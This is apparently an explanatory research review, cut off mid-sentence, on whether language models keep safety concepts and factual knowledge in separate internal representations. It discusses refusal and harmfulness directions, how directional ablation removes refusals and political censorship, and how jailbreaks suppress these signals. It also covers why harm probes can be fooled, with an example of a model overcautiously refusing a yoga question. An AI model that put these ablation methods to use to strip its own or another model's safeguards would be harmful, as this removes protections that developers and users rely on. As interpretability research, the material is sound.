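# Whether safety-relevant and factual concepts share internal representations in language models

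## What it means for two concepts to share a representation

While a language model processes a request, it computes information about the request, such as whether it is harmful or touches a topic the developer trained the model to avoid. It also draws on information about the world, such as the fact that Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing in 1989. Researchers who study the insides of these models want to know whether a model stores and uses these two kinds of information separately. For example, if they removed whatever marks Tiananmen as a forbidden topic, would the model also lose the information about what happened there?

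A developer may want to relax a model's overcautious refusals without making it less accurate, or to delete dangerous knowledge without deleting the ordinary chemistry around it. Whether this is possible depends partly on whether safety-relevant and factual concepts share a representation. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) removed a political-sensitivity signal from four models. Three then gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers, while the fourth substituted other events, such as Pearl Harbor. This could mean that the fourth model represented the facts and their political sensitivity together, but that depends on what "sharing a representation" means. The term has several meanings, and two concepts can share a representation in one sense but not in another.

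### Activations and directions

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed here. Researchers call the list at a given layer and token an activation, and treat it as a vector in a space with one dimension for each number. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, that space has 4,096 dimensions.

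Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer takes a vector called the residual stream as input and adds its own output to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) write each layer as two additions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Attention heads first add information copied from the current token and earlier ones, then the multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds a transformation of the result. Since every layer adds to the same vector, a change made to the residual stream at layer 12 reaches the input of every later layer.

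In the usual picture, each concept has a direction in this space (a vector of length 1), and an activation is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. To measure a concept's strength, one takes the dot product of the activation and the concept's direction, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. This picture is an approximation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish the strong claim that all concepts are directions from the weak claim that some are, and list counterexamples to the strong one. For instance, days of the week lie around a circle, which takes two dimensions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim almost certainly false for transformers, but treats directions as a good working approximation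 for many concepts.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a capable model presumably tracks far more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks represent the extra concepts by letting directions overlap a little, which they called superposition. They trained small networks on artificial data and found that five features sharing two dimensions formed a pentagon once each feature was absent 90 percent of the time. The overlap causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if two neighbours are each active at strength 1, a reading along either one returns 1.31 instead of 1 (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

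The overlap between two concepts' directions can be measured by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, some of these directions must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical lower bound. With n directions in d dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine of at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))) in absolute value. For a million concepts in 4,096 dimensions, that is only about 0.016. Many small overlaps can add up when many concepts are active at once, but a shortage of dimensions cannot by itself explain a large overlap between two particular concepts.

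*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where a model reuses dimensions for unrelated concepts that almost never occur together (its example is marine biology and abstract algebra), from structural interference, where concepts share dimensions because they are related in the data. A marker for "forbidden topic" and the facts about that topic nearly always occur together, so any substantial overlap between their representations is more likely to be structural than incidental.

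### Estimating a direction

Researchers have to estimate the directions, and the simplest estimate is the difference in means. They run the model on prompts that contain the concept and on contrasting prompts that lack it, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues used this method with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to obtain a direction for refusal. Frank used it with 24 prompts on topics that the Chinese government censors and 24 matched controls to obtain a direction for political sensitivity.

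A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a concept from activations. It is often weaker evidence than an average. Frank's probes separated politically sensitive prompts from controls with 100 percent accuracy on the training prompts in all nine models tested. In Qwen3-8B, so did probes for food against technology and probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With 48 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can find a plane that separates any grouping. Accuracy on prompts held out of training is more informative. On those, probes trained on the true labels scored between 73 and 100 percent depending on the model, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50 percent.

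Even a good probe shows only that information is present. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from the claim that the rest of the network uses the information to produce its output, which takes an intervention to test. They also give an example of how much a probe's accuracy can depend on how the concept is defined. Probes on a network trained to play the board game Othello were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at distinguishing black stones from white, but 99 percent accurate at distinguishing "mine" from "yours".

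A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels. It takes an activation h, computes a much longer list of coefficients z, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as Dz + c, where each column of D is a direction and c is a constant. Researchers call each coefficient with its column a feature, and usually name it after the texts that activate it most. SAEs can make concepts look shared when the model represents them separately, or separate when the model shares them. Shi and colleagues describe how an SAE with too few features tends to merge correlated concepts, so a single feature that fires for both "censored topic" and "Beijing, 1989" may result from the SAE's small size rather than from a representation shared in the model. Large SAEs tend to split one concept into several features. On artificial data with two true features, a 1,000-feature SAE scored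 better on the training objective than the best two-feature one.

### Changing a direction

To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the model's activations along that direction while it runs. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activation, or clamping an SAE feature at a chosen value. In the best-known example, which Lee and colleagues cite, raising a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model write more about the bridge.

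Directional ablation subtracts the direction instead. For an activation h and a direction v of length 1, the new activation is

h' = h − a(h·v)v

where h·v is the reading along v and a is the strength of the ablation. At a = 1 the formula removes the component along v exactly, and this is the version Arditi and colleagues applied, at every layer and every token. They also show that one can build it permanently into the model, by editing each weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it never writes along v. At a = 2 the component comes back with its sign reversed. Above 2 it is reversed and enlarged.

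A three-dimensional example shows how this affects a neighbouring concept. Let v = (1, 0, 0) be the direction for political sensitivity and f = (0.6, 0.8, 0) the direction for some fact, so their cosine is 0.6. Let g = (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to v, be the direction for another fact. The activation is h = (3, 4, 0).

| Strength a | New activation | Reading along f | Reading along g | Length of activation |
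|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 4, 0) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | (0, 4, 0) | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | (−3, 4, 0) | 1.4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | (−21, 4, 0) | −9.4 | 4 | 21.4 |
| 20 | (−57, 4, 0) | −31 | 4 | 57.1 |

The reading along f is 5 − 1.8a, so exact removal (a = 1) reduces it by about a third, from 5 to 3.2. At a = 8 it falls to −9.4, a value the model may never have produced in training. The reading along g stays at 4 for every value of a.

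In the sweep on Qwen3-8B, Frank used strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20, and the text lost coherence at 20. All of these values go beyond removing the political-sensitivity signal and reverse it. An experiment at a = 8 therefore shows what the model does when the signal is reversed and seven times its original size, rather than what it does without the signal.

In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) prove for an idealised model that the unwanted effect of changing one feature has an upper bound that grows with the square of the strength of the change and the square of the feature's overlap with other features. Doubling the strength therefore quadruples the bound. They also find that the features of an SAE inside Google's Gemma 2 2B did not become closer to perpendicular unless training penalised overlap.

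### Four things "shared" can mean

In the simplest sense, two concepts share a representation when their directions are aligned, as v and f are above. The cosine between the directions measures this alignment, and the arithmetic in the table follows from it.

Concepts that need more than one dimension can overlap even when the directions extracted for them are orthogonal. Suppose one concept occupies the plane spanned by the first and second axes, and another the plane spanned by the second and third. A researcher who extracts the first axis for one concept and the third for the other will measure a cosine of zero, even though both planes contain the second axis. Researchers call these overlapping subspaces. Ablating either extracted direction doesn't change the reading along the other, but ablating the second axis damages both concepts.

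Two concepts can also depend on the same parts of the network. For example, a single attention head might copy both the year of an event and the fact that it is taboo from the token "Tiananmen" to the end of the prompt, and write them along perpendicular directions. Editing the activations could then change one without the other, but editing the head's weights might well change both. This kind of sharing matters most for methods that retrain a model or edit its weights, and cosine similarity between activations does not detect it.

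Finally, people call two concepts shared, or entangled, when an intervention on one has a side effect on the other, for example when removing a model's censorship also makes it get facts wrong. This describes only the model's behaviour, which could result from any of the other three kinds of sharing or from unrelated damage caused by the intervention.

### Why a low cosine does not prove independence

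In a high-dimensional space, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine between them averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d in d dimensions, which for 4,096 dimensions is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.02 is therefore unremarkable, while one of 0.6 would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier line of research that took nearly perpendicular concept vectors as a sign that the concepts were causally separable, until others showed that the vectors for random concepts are nearly perpendicular too.

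The estimate may also be poor if it is based on too few prompts. Frank first measured a cosine of 0.83 between the political-sensitivity direction and a direction for harmful requests in the model Yi-1.5-9B, using 8 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The cosine fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs.

A more basic difficulty is that angles depend partly on the coordinates. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to a network's word vectors, undo it in the weights that read them, and obtain a network that computes exactly the same thing, but the angles between the vectors can change. For example, a transformation that leaves (1, 0) in place and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) changes the cosine between them from 0 to 0.71. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the general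 point that overlap between features depends on the choice of metric. The ordinary cosine is a convenient choice, but it has no privileged status.

If v and g are perpendicular, ablating v leaves the reading along g unchanged at the point of the intervention, but it can still affect what later layers do with that reading, because they combine directions non-linearly. Suppose a neuron in the next MLP adds the readings along v and g, subtracts 5, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. With h = (3, 4, 0), it outputs 3 + 4 − 5 = 2. After exact ablation of v, the sum is 4 − 5 = −1, so the neuron outputs zero. If the model used that neuron to retrieve more information about g, that information is lost, even though the reading along g is still 4. Similar effects occur in real models. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues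 (2025) found that ablating one of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. Frank found that ablating the direction for harmful requests in Qwen3-8B removed political censorship, although that direction's cosine with the political-sensitivity direction was only about 0.05.

### Why a side effect does not prove sharing

The opposite mistake is to infer from factual errors after an intervention that the model stored those facts together with the concept removed. The intervention may have removed the facts as well, because a difference in means picks up everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, including things the researcher did not intend. Suppose a model represents political sensitivity along (1, 0, 0) and knowledge of a certain event along (0, 1, 0). If activations average (3, 4, 0) on prompts about the event and (0, 0, 0) on control prompts,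 the difference in means is (3, 4, 0). Ablating that direction reduces the average event activation to zero, which removes the knowledge along with the sensitivity even though the model stores them separately. Matched controls help, but a control prompt about a different massacre still involves a different city and year, so the difference can still include facts about the event.

Setting a component to zero can also do damage. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) argues that zero doesn't mean the concept is absent, because typical activations are far from the origin. The paper recommends setting the component to its average on prompts without the concept. If that average were 2 in the worked example, the reading along f would fall from 5 to 4.4 instead of 3.2, so two thirds of the apparent side effect would come from pushing the component below its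 normal level. In Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, a recurrent language model, setting the refusal component to zero produced strings of digits and fragments, while the corrected method produced fluent text.

Stronger interventions do more general harm. Shi and colleagues summarise a comparison of steering methods in which every method made models steadily worse at following instructions as its strength rose. They also describe attempts to erase concepts from image generators by pushing SAE features to negative values. At a typical setting, between 45 and 100 percent of the altered activations fell outside the range of sizes that the unaltered model produces, and 43 to 61 percent of the images had visible defects, compared with 1 or 2 percent normally. Much of the damage came from pushing the features, which had located the concept well enough. Using the same features only to detect the concept, and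 replacing the affected patches by other means, cut one method's defect rate from 57 to 16 percent.

Two concepts are entangled only if changing one disturbs the other more than an equally strong arbitrary change would, so a side effect alone is not enough evidence. Matching the strength is easy to get wrong because ablation moves an activation by *a* times its component along the chosen direction. Along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, that component is typically only about 1.6 percent of the activation's length, so at *a* = 8 a random control shifts the activation by roughly an eighth of its length. If a censored prompt's activation had 30 percent of its length along the political-sensitivity direction, the same *a* would shift it by 2.4 times its length, about nineteen times as far. A fair control has to move the activation the same distance, and the experiment has to measure the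 control's effect on facts as well as refusals.

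## How models represent harmful content

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and researchers first searched for a safety concept in these models by studying what causes refusals. They found a direction that controls refusal. Later work showed that a model's representation of whether a request is harmful is largely separate from that direction, and that several directions can control refusal. An experiment that removes "the safety concept" from a model and then tests its factual knowledge could therefore be removing the representation of harmfulness or one or more of the refusal directions.

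### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. A chat model wraps each message in a template, so a few fixed tokens follow the user's instruction and mark where the reply begins. Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions at each of these tokens and each layer, which gave a list of candidate directions. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts while changing other behaviour least.

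They then tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and ablating the direction sharply reduced the refusals. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". A reply without such a phrase could still be harmless or incoherent, so a second model also judged whether each reply was unsafe. To test whether the direction was sufficient, they added it while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those too. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

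The claim that the refusal direction is necessary for refusal holds less well for some models than for others. On a second set of requests, Llama 2 7B with this direction ablated gave harmful replies 79.9 percent of the time without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but only 22.6 percent of the time with Meta's default one. This suggests that Llama 2 could still refuse through some other mechanism.

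In a later replication, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models from three separate pretraining runs on the same data. Across twelve of these models, each with a billion parameters, ablating the refusal direction raised the average share of plainly harmful requests that the models did not refuse from 26 to 94 percent. To check whether the effect depended on that particular direction, they also ablated a random direction in three of the models, which changed the share by at most 2.5 percentage points.

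The refusal directions from different pretraining runs were almost perpendicular, with a mean cosine of −0.02. But after a rotation aligned two models' activations, one model's direction removed on average 90 percent as much refusal in the other model as that model's own direction did. The runs had apparently learned something similar in different coordinates, so the cosine between two models' directions is not very informative unless the models are aligned first.

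These experiments show the direction's effects but don't establish what it represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and accepted nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference in means could reflect the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse it, or both.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Testing whether a model's activations reflect harmfulness or refusal requires requests that the model wrongly accepts or refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They compared the activations for these with two reference clusters, one of refused harmful instructions and one of accepted harmless ones. An accepted harmful instruction should fall near the refused harmful ones if activations cluster by harmfulness,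 and near the accepted harmless ones if they cluster by whether the model is about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues found both patterns, at different tokens. At the last token of the instruction, activations clustered by harmfulness, regardless of how the model responded. At the last token of the template that follows the instruction, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. The model has seen the whole instruction by both points, but it computes a separate activation at each, so the two can carry different information. They compared these positions because models refuse less often when the template tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggested that the decision to refuse forms there.

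The difference in means at the instruction's last token gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine with the refusal direction was about 0.1 in Llama 2. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) obtained 0.16 for GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. Both values are small, though several times larger than two random directions would typically give in a space of thousands of dimensions.

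These cosines also depend on where in the text refusal is measured. When Reblitz-Richardson took both directions from GPT-OSS at the instruction's last token and rescaled the dimensions to have equal variance, the cosine was 0.977. The two contrasts used largely the same prompts at that token, so the directions could hardly have differed. When refusal was measured inside the reasoning that GPT-OSS writes before it answers, the rescaled cosine was 0.49. The figure of 0.16 therefore reflects a difference in position as well as a difference in concept.

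The distinction helps explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally moved the activation at the template's last token towards the "accept" cluster, but for some, the activation at the instruction's last token still lay firmly on the harmful side. Training a model to accept harmful instructions also left its harmfulness signal nearly unchanged, so researchers have proposed safeguards that monitor this signal. However, *HARC* (2026), which uses the same pair of directions, reports that jailbreaks work by suppressing both, including the one for harmfulness, before the model starts its reply.

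### The reply-inversion test

Clusters don't show how the model uses this information, and ordinary steering is ambiguous because adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which harmfulness and refusal call for opposite answers. After the instruction, they ask the model whether the prompt could cause harm, and it must answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering that makes the model treat the request as more harmful should move it towards "Certainly", while steering that makes it more likely to produce words of refusal should move it towards "No".

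Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | Answer without steering | Change to the activations | Answer with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add the refusal direction | No |

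The last row is the most informative. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, adding it to a request about bombs should have made "Certainly" even more likely. Instead, the model answered that the request could not cause harm. The result also suggests that the name "refusal direction" overstates what the direction does. Answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it, so the direction may promote negative or refusing words more than a decision to decline.

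Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test on newer models with mixed results. Adding the harmfulness direction flipped only 33 percent of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 23 percent at first, but none in a rerun that compared it with a random direction of the same strength. In that rerun, it also pushed the answers towards "safe". The causal evidence from this replication therefore depends on the Qwen result.

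### Several refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues described refusal as one-dimensional because they found one direction that controlled it, but this doesn't rule out others. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for more. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to stop the model from refusing harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

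They found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every vector of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least zero,

where b₁ to b_N are perpendicular to one another. The coefficients can't be negative, because a negative one would push against refusal. Models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families all had cones of up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. This decline was faster in small models. A possible reason is that they have less room: the residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the smallest Qwen 2.5 model tested and 5,120 in the largest. The directions from this search also did less damage than the difference in means on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, so some of the side effects of removing refusal come from how researchers estimate the direction.

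Perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activation and the other direction unchanged at every layer considered.

They penalised violations of this criterion during the search and found several directions that nearly met it and still controlled refusal, each less strongly than the one before. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions at once removed more refusal, and ablating four together removed more than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, which suggests that the independent directions act on different parts of the refusal mechanism.

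There are two reasons for caution. First, a search can find a direction that would control refusal but that no ordinary text activates. Wollschläger and colleagues tested one of the independent directions and found that adding certain strings to a harmful prompt reduced activation along it, so text can at least influence that direction. Second, they trained all the directions on the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be. Still, *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025), which studied how safety training shifts activations, also found more than one direction involved.

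### What the decision to refuse depends on

A model's refusals might depend on a broad representation of right and wrong, or on something narrower. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with a moral subspace, a set of directions along which activations for moral and neutral texts differ. The texts came from three collections of moral stories, fables and ethical judgements.

Refusal forms at a template token where activations vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so the usual comparisons, such as the angle between refusal and this subspace, are unreliable there. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, even moral directions left out of the subspace overlapped with it less at that token than random directions can, so a low overlap for refusal would not show that refusal is unrelated to morality.

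Swapping activations gives a better test. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests that led OLMo to opposite moral judgements, and moved the part of the activation along the first 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions of the moral subspace from one request in each pair to the other. The table gives the fraction of the full swap's effect that each partial swap reproduced.

| Moral directions swapped | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
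|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As the swap included more moral directions, its effect on moral judgement kept growing, but its effect on refusal levelled off after three. Swapping a single harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the effect on refusal, at least as much as any of the moral swaps. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a fairly narrow signal of harm, and about three quarters of what drives it lies outside the moral subspace. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 95 percent interval for the overall difference between judgement and refusal includes zero (−0.07 to 0.39). OLMo also refuses few harmful requests, and declined only about 17 percent of the most severe ones in one test of harmful intent.

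Other models gave different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, swapping the moral directions reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. Llama's refusals appear to depend on much of the same moral content as its judgements. Results for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson had only correlations for GPT-OSS, which suggested that its refusals track harm.

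Removing refusal can impair moral judgement in one model and barely affect it in another. Ablating the refusal direction in OLMo cut refusals from 25 percent to zero and only lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75 to 73 percent. In Llama, it lowered that accuracy from 75 to 60 percent. Matched random ablations left Llama's accuracy at about 75 percent, so refusal and moral judgement count as entangled in that model. A developer who had tested only OLMo would have concluded that refusal can be removed with little effect on moral judgement.

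### What comes from pretraining

Safety training comes after a model has learned from a large body of general text. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction in Language Models*, looked at whether the representations of pretrained models distinguish safe from unsafe content. For each model, they found the layer where the two kinds of text were easiest to separate, and a simple linear classifier at that layer was enough to tell them apart. This method detected unsafe content, toxicity and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes) across eight domains and 16 languages besides English.

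*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) appears to contradict this, holding that safety training creates the separation and that removing the training collapses it. The two accounts may rest on different measurements. *Detecting Safety Training Modification* takes activations at the final token of the prompt. If the prompt includes a chat template, this is where Zhao and colleagues found that models represent refusal rather than harmfulness, and one would expect refusal to depend on safety training.

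Ai2 has released copies of OLMo 3 from many stages of training, and they support this reading. Reblitz-Richardson found that the moral subspace already had a cosine of 0.87 with its final pretraining form after 1,000 steps, and of 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning on example conversations then rotated it by about 40 degrees, and later stages left it there. The refusal direction changed far more, with a cosine of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model, about twice what chance could plausibly produce. This suggests that OLMo learned its moral concepts from general text and most of its refusal mechanism from later training.

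### What harm probes detect

Most of these findings depend on the assumption that a direction separating harmful from harmless prompts tracks harmfulness. However, the harmful prompts are typically short commands with alarming words, and the harmless ones typically differ in style and subject matter, so a probe can separate the two sets using any of these differences.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes for harmful prompts on the final layer of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy exceeded 98 percent on held-out prompts from the collections used in training, but the same probes did badly on other collections. Probes trained on one set of forbidden questions recognised between 0 and 7.5 percent of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard collection, depending on the model. On the original collections, a classifier that only counted words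 and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to be harmless while keeping their form, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes correctly labelled only 8 to 37 percent of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that used alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes had evidently learned phrasing and trigger words.

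Wang and colleagues show that when style and harmfulness go together in the training prompts, a probe can reach near-perfect accuracy from style alone, so training does not push it to find a representation of harmfulness even if the model has one. Their experiments do not establish their broader conclusion that the representations themselves may capture shallow patterns.

Harm directions taken from OLMo at initialisation, before any training, already separate harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of around 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An untrained network can separate them because different words still produce different activations. Rewriting the test prompts in other vocabulary lowers the AUROC at early stages to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some kinds of harm, but prompts about violence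 and privacy remain easy to separate.

Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction has another weakness because it comes from a single token. Chang and colleagues extracted harm directions in the same way, from the last token of the instruction, in models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 runs, the identity of that token alone explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the readings. This is likely due to punctuation, since 84 percent of the harmful instructions used to estimate the direction ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19 percent of the harmless ones. In the other four runs, the last token's identity explained only 3 to 5 percent of the variation, and Chang and colleagues do not know what the direction tracked.

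The result means that the clustering at the last instruction token needs a control for how the instructions end. It doesn't show that the original harmfulness direction detects punctuation, because it came from billion-parameter models and the prompts differed from those of Zhao and colleagues. Punctuation also wouldn't easily explain why adding the direction changed a model's answer about whether a cake recipe could cause harm.

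Some of the harm signal remains under stricter tests. When OLMo's harm directions have to separate harmful prompts from harmless rewrites of the same form, the untrained network scores close to chance and the score rises during training, as expected if the model is learning to represent harmfulness. Steering results are consistent with this explanation. Directions from the earliest stages of training mostly make the finished model incoherent, whereas later ones change how often it refuses. Adding the later directions can push refusals close to 100 percent, but subtracting them reduces refusals only modestly, so harmfulness is probably one of several inputs to the decision to refuse.

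Chang and colleagues also removed the effect of the last token by comparing only prompts that ended in the same token. In the recipes where the last token had explained almost everything, the harm readings still had a correlation of 0.74 between models from different pretraining runs after this correction. The correlation therefore reflects something beyond punctuation, but that may not be harmfulness, because the prompts could still differ in wording and subject.

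The evidence for the refusal direction is stronger. When two models scored differently along this direction on the same jailbreak prompt, the higher-scoring model tended to refuse more often. The correlation was 0.575 before Chang and colleagues removed the effect of the last token and 0.580 afterwards. For the harm direction, the corresponding correlation never exceeded 0.14 in absolute value.

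## How models represent facts and truth

"Factual" can refer to two things a model might represent: the content of a fact, such as the year and place of the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the truth value of a statement, which distinguishes "The Tiananmen Square massacre happened in 1989" from the same sentence with the year changed to 1979. A model needs the content to complete a sentence about the massacre. It could use a representation of truth to judge whether someone else's sentence is true, on this subject or any other. Removing a safety concept could damage one without damaging the other, so an experiment has to measure them separately.

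### Recalling a fact step by step

Researchers studying factual recall usually treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In the prompt "The Tiananmen Square massacre took place in the city of", the subject is the massacre, the relation is location, and the object is "Beijing", which the model should produce next.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing to find which activations matter for such an answer. They first run the model normally and store its activations. They then run it with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually spoils the answer. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one stored activation, at one layer and one token. The effect of that activation is

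effect = P(answer with noise and the restored activation) − P(answer with noise)

In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts. Restoring the activation at layer 15 on the last token of the subject brought back 8.7 points. MLP outputs at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention outputs for 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers store facts. In their account, an MLP receives an activation that identifies the subject and adds properties of that subject to the residual stream. The method is less precise than these figures suggest, because researchers usually restore several adjacent layers at once. One example in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) restores ten.

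*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how the answer gets from the subject to the end of the prompt in GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-J. In the early layers, MLPs add many attributes of the subject to the activation at its last token ("massacre" in the example). When Geva and colleagues translated GPT-2's activation for "Roman Republic" into vocabulary words, the top words included "Rome", "Augustus", "conquered" and "Caesar". Cancelling the early MLP updates cut the share of subject-related words among the top 50 by about 88 percent, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30 percent. The activation for the massacre would presumably encode the year as well as the city, although completing the prompt requires only the city.

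Information about the relation then moves from "took place in the city of" to the last token of the prompt, after which attention heads in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the subject token. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in these layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. The heads do more than copy the most prominent attribute. When attention extracted the answer, it ranked first in the attention output but only about 1,000th on average in the subject's activation, out of some 50,000 vocabulary entries. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in 68 percent of queries in GPT-2.

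Several heads contribute to one answer, and their outputs add up. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that some heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes, including ones the prompt doesn't ask for. Other heads attend to the relation and promote answers of the right type without favouring the correct one, and a third group does both. In the Tiananmen example, subject heads might promote "Beijing" and "1989" while relation heads promote cities in general, so that "Beijing" gets the highest total.

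This suggests one way an intervention could produce confabulation. If it weakened the subject's contribution and left the relation's contribution intact, the model would still name a city, but possibly the wrong one. A substituted event, like the Pearl Harbor answers in Frank's experiment, could arise similarly, although nobody has traced those answers through the network.

### What later work corrected

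The early studies used GPT-style models, while most of the censorship experiments use Chinese ones. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. GPT and Llama models followed the earlier pattern, but in Qwen models, including one that DeepSeek had trained further, attention in the earliest layers mattered more than the MLPs at the last subject token. Zeroing out each component's output supported this result, but a different test did not. In that test, keeping the attention outputs in their noisy state barely reduced the effect of restoring the subject's activation.

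*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, in causal tracing on four models, including a Qwen model, early-to-middle MLPs at the last subject token were the main site of recall in all four. Early attention also contributed in the Qwen model, but less than the MLPs did, so it is unsettled how much Qwen models depend on early attention for recall.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) challenges the more basic idea that a fact has a location at all. Hochman and colleagues looked for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject of a prompt for the model to answer correctly. For a prompt asking for Angela Merkel's mother tongue, they fed the activations for Bill Gates to as many layers as they could while the model still answered "German". The remaining layers, which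 needed the activations for Merkel, form a minimal path.

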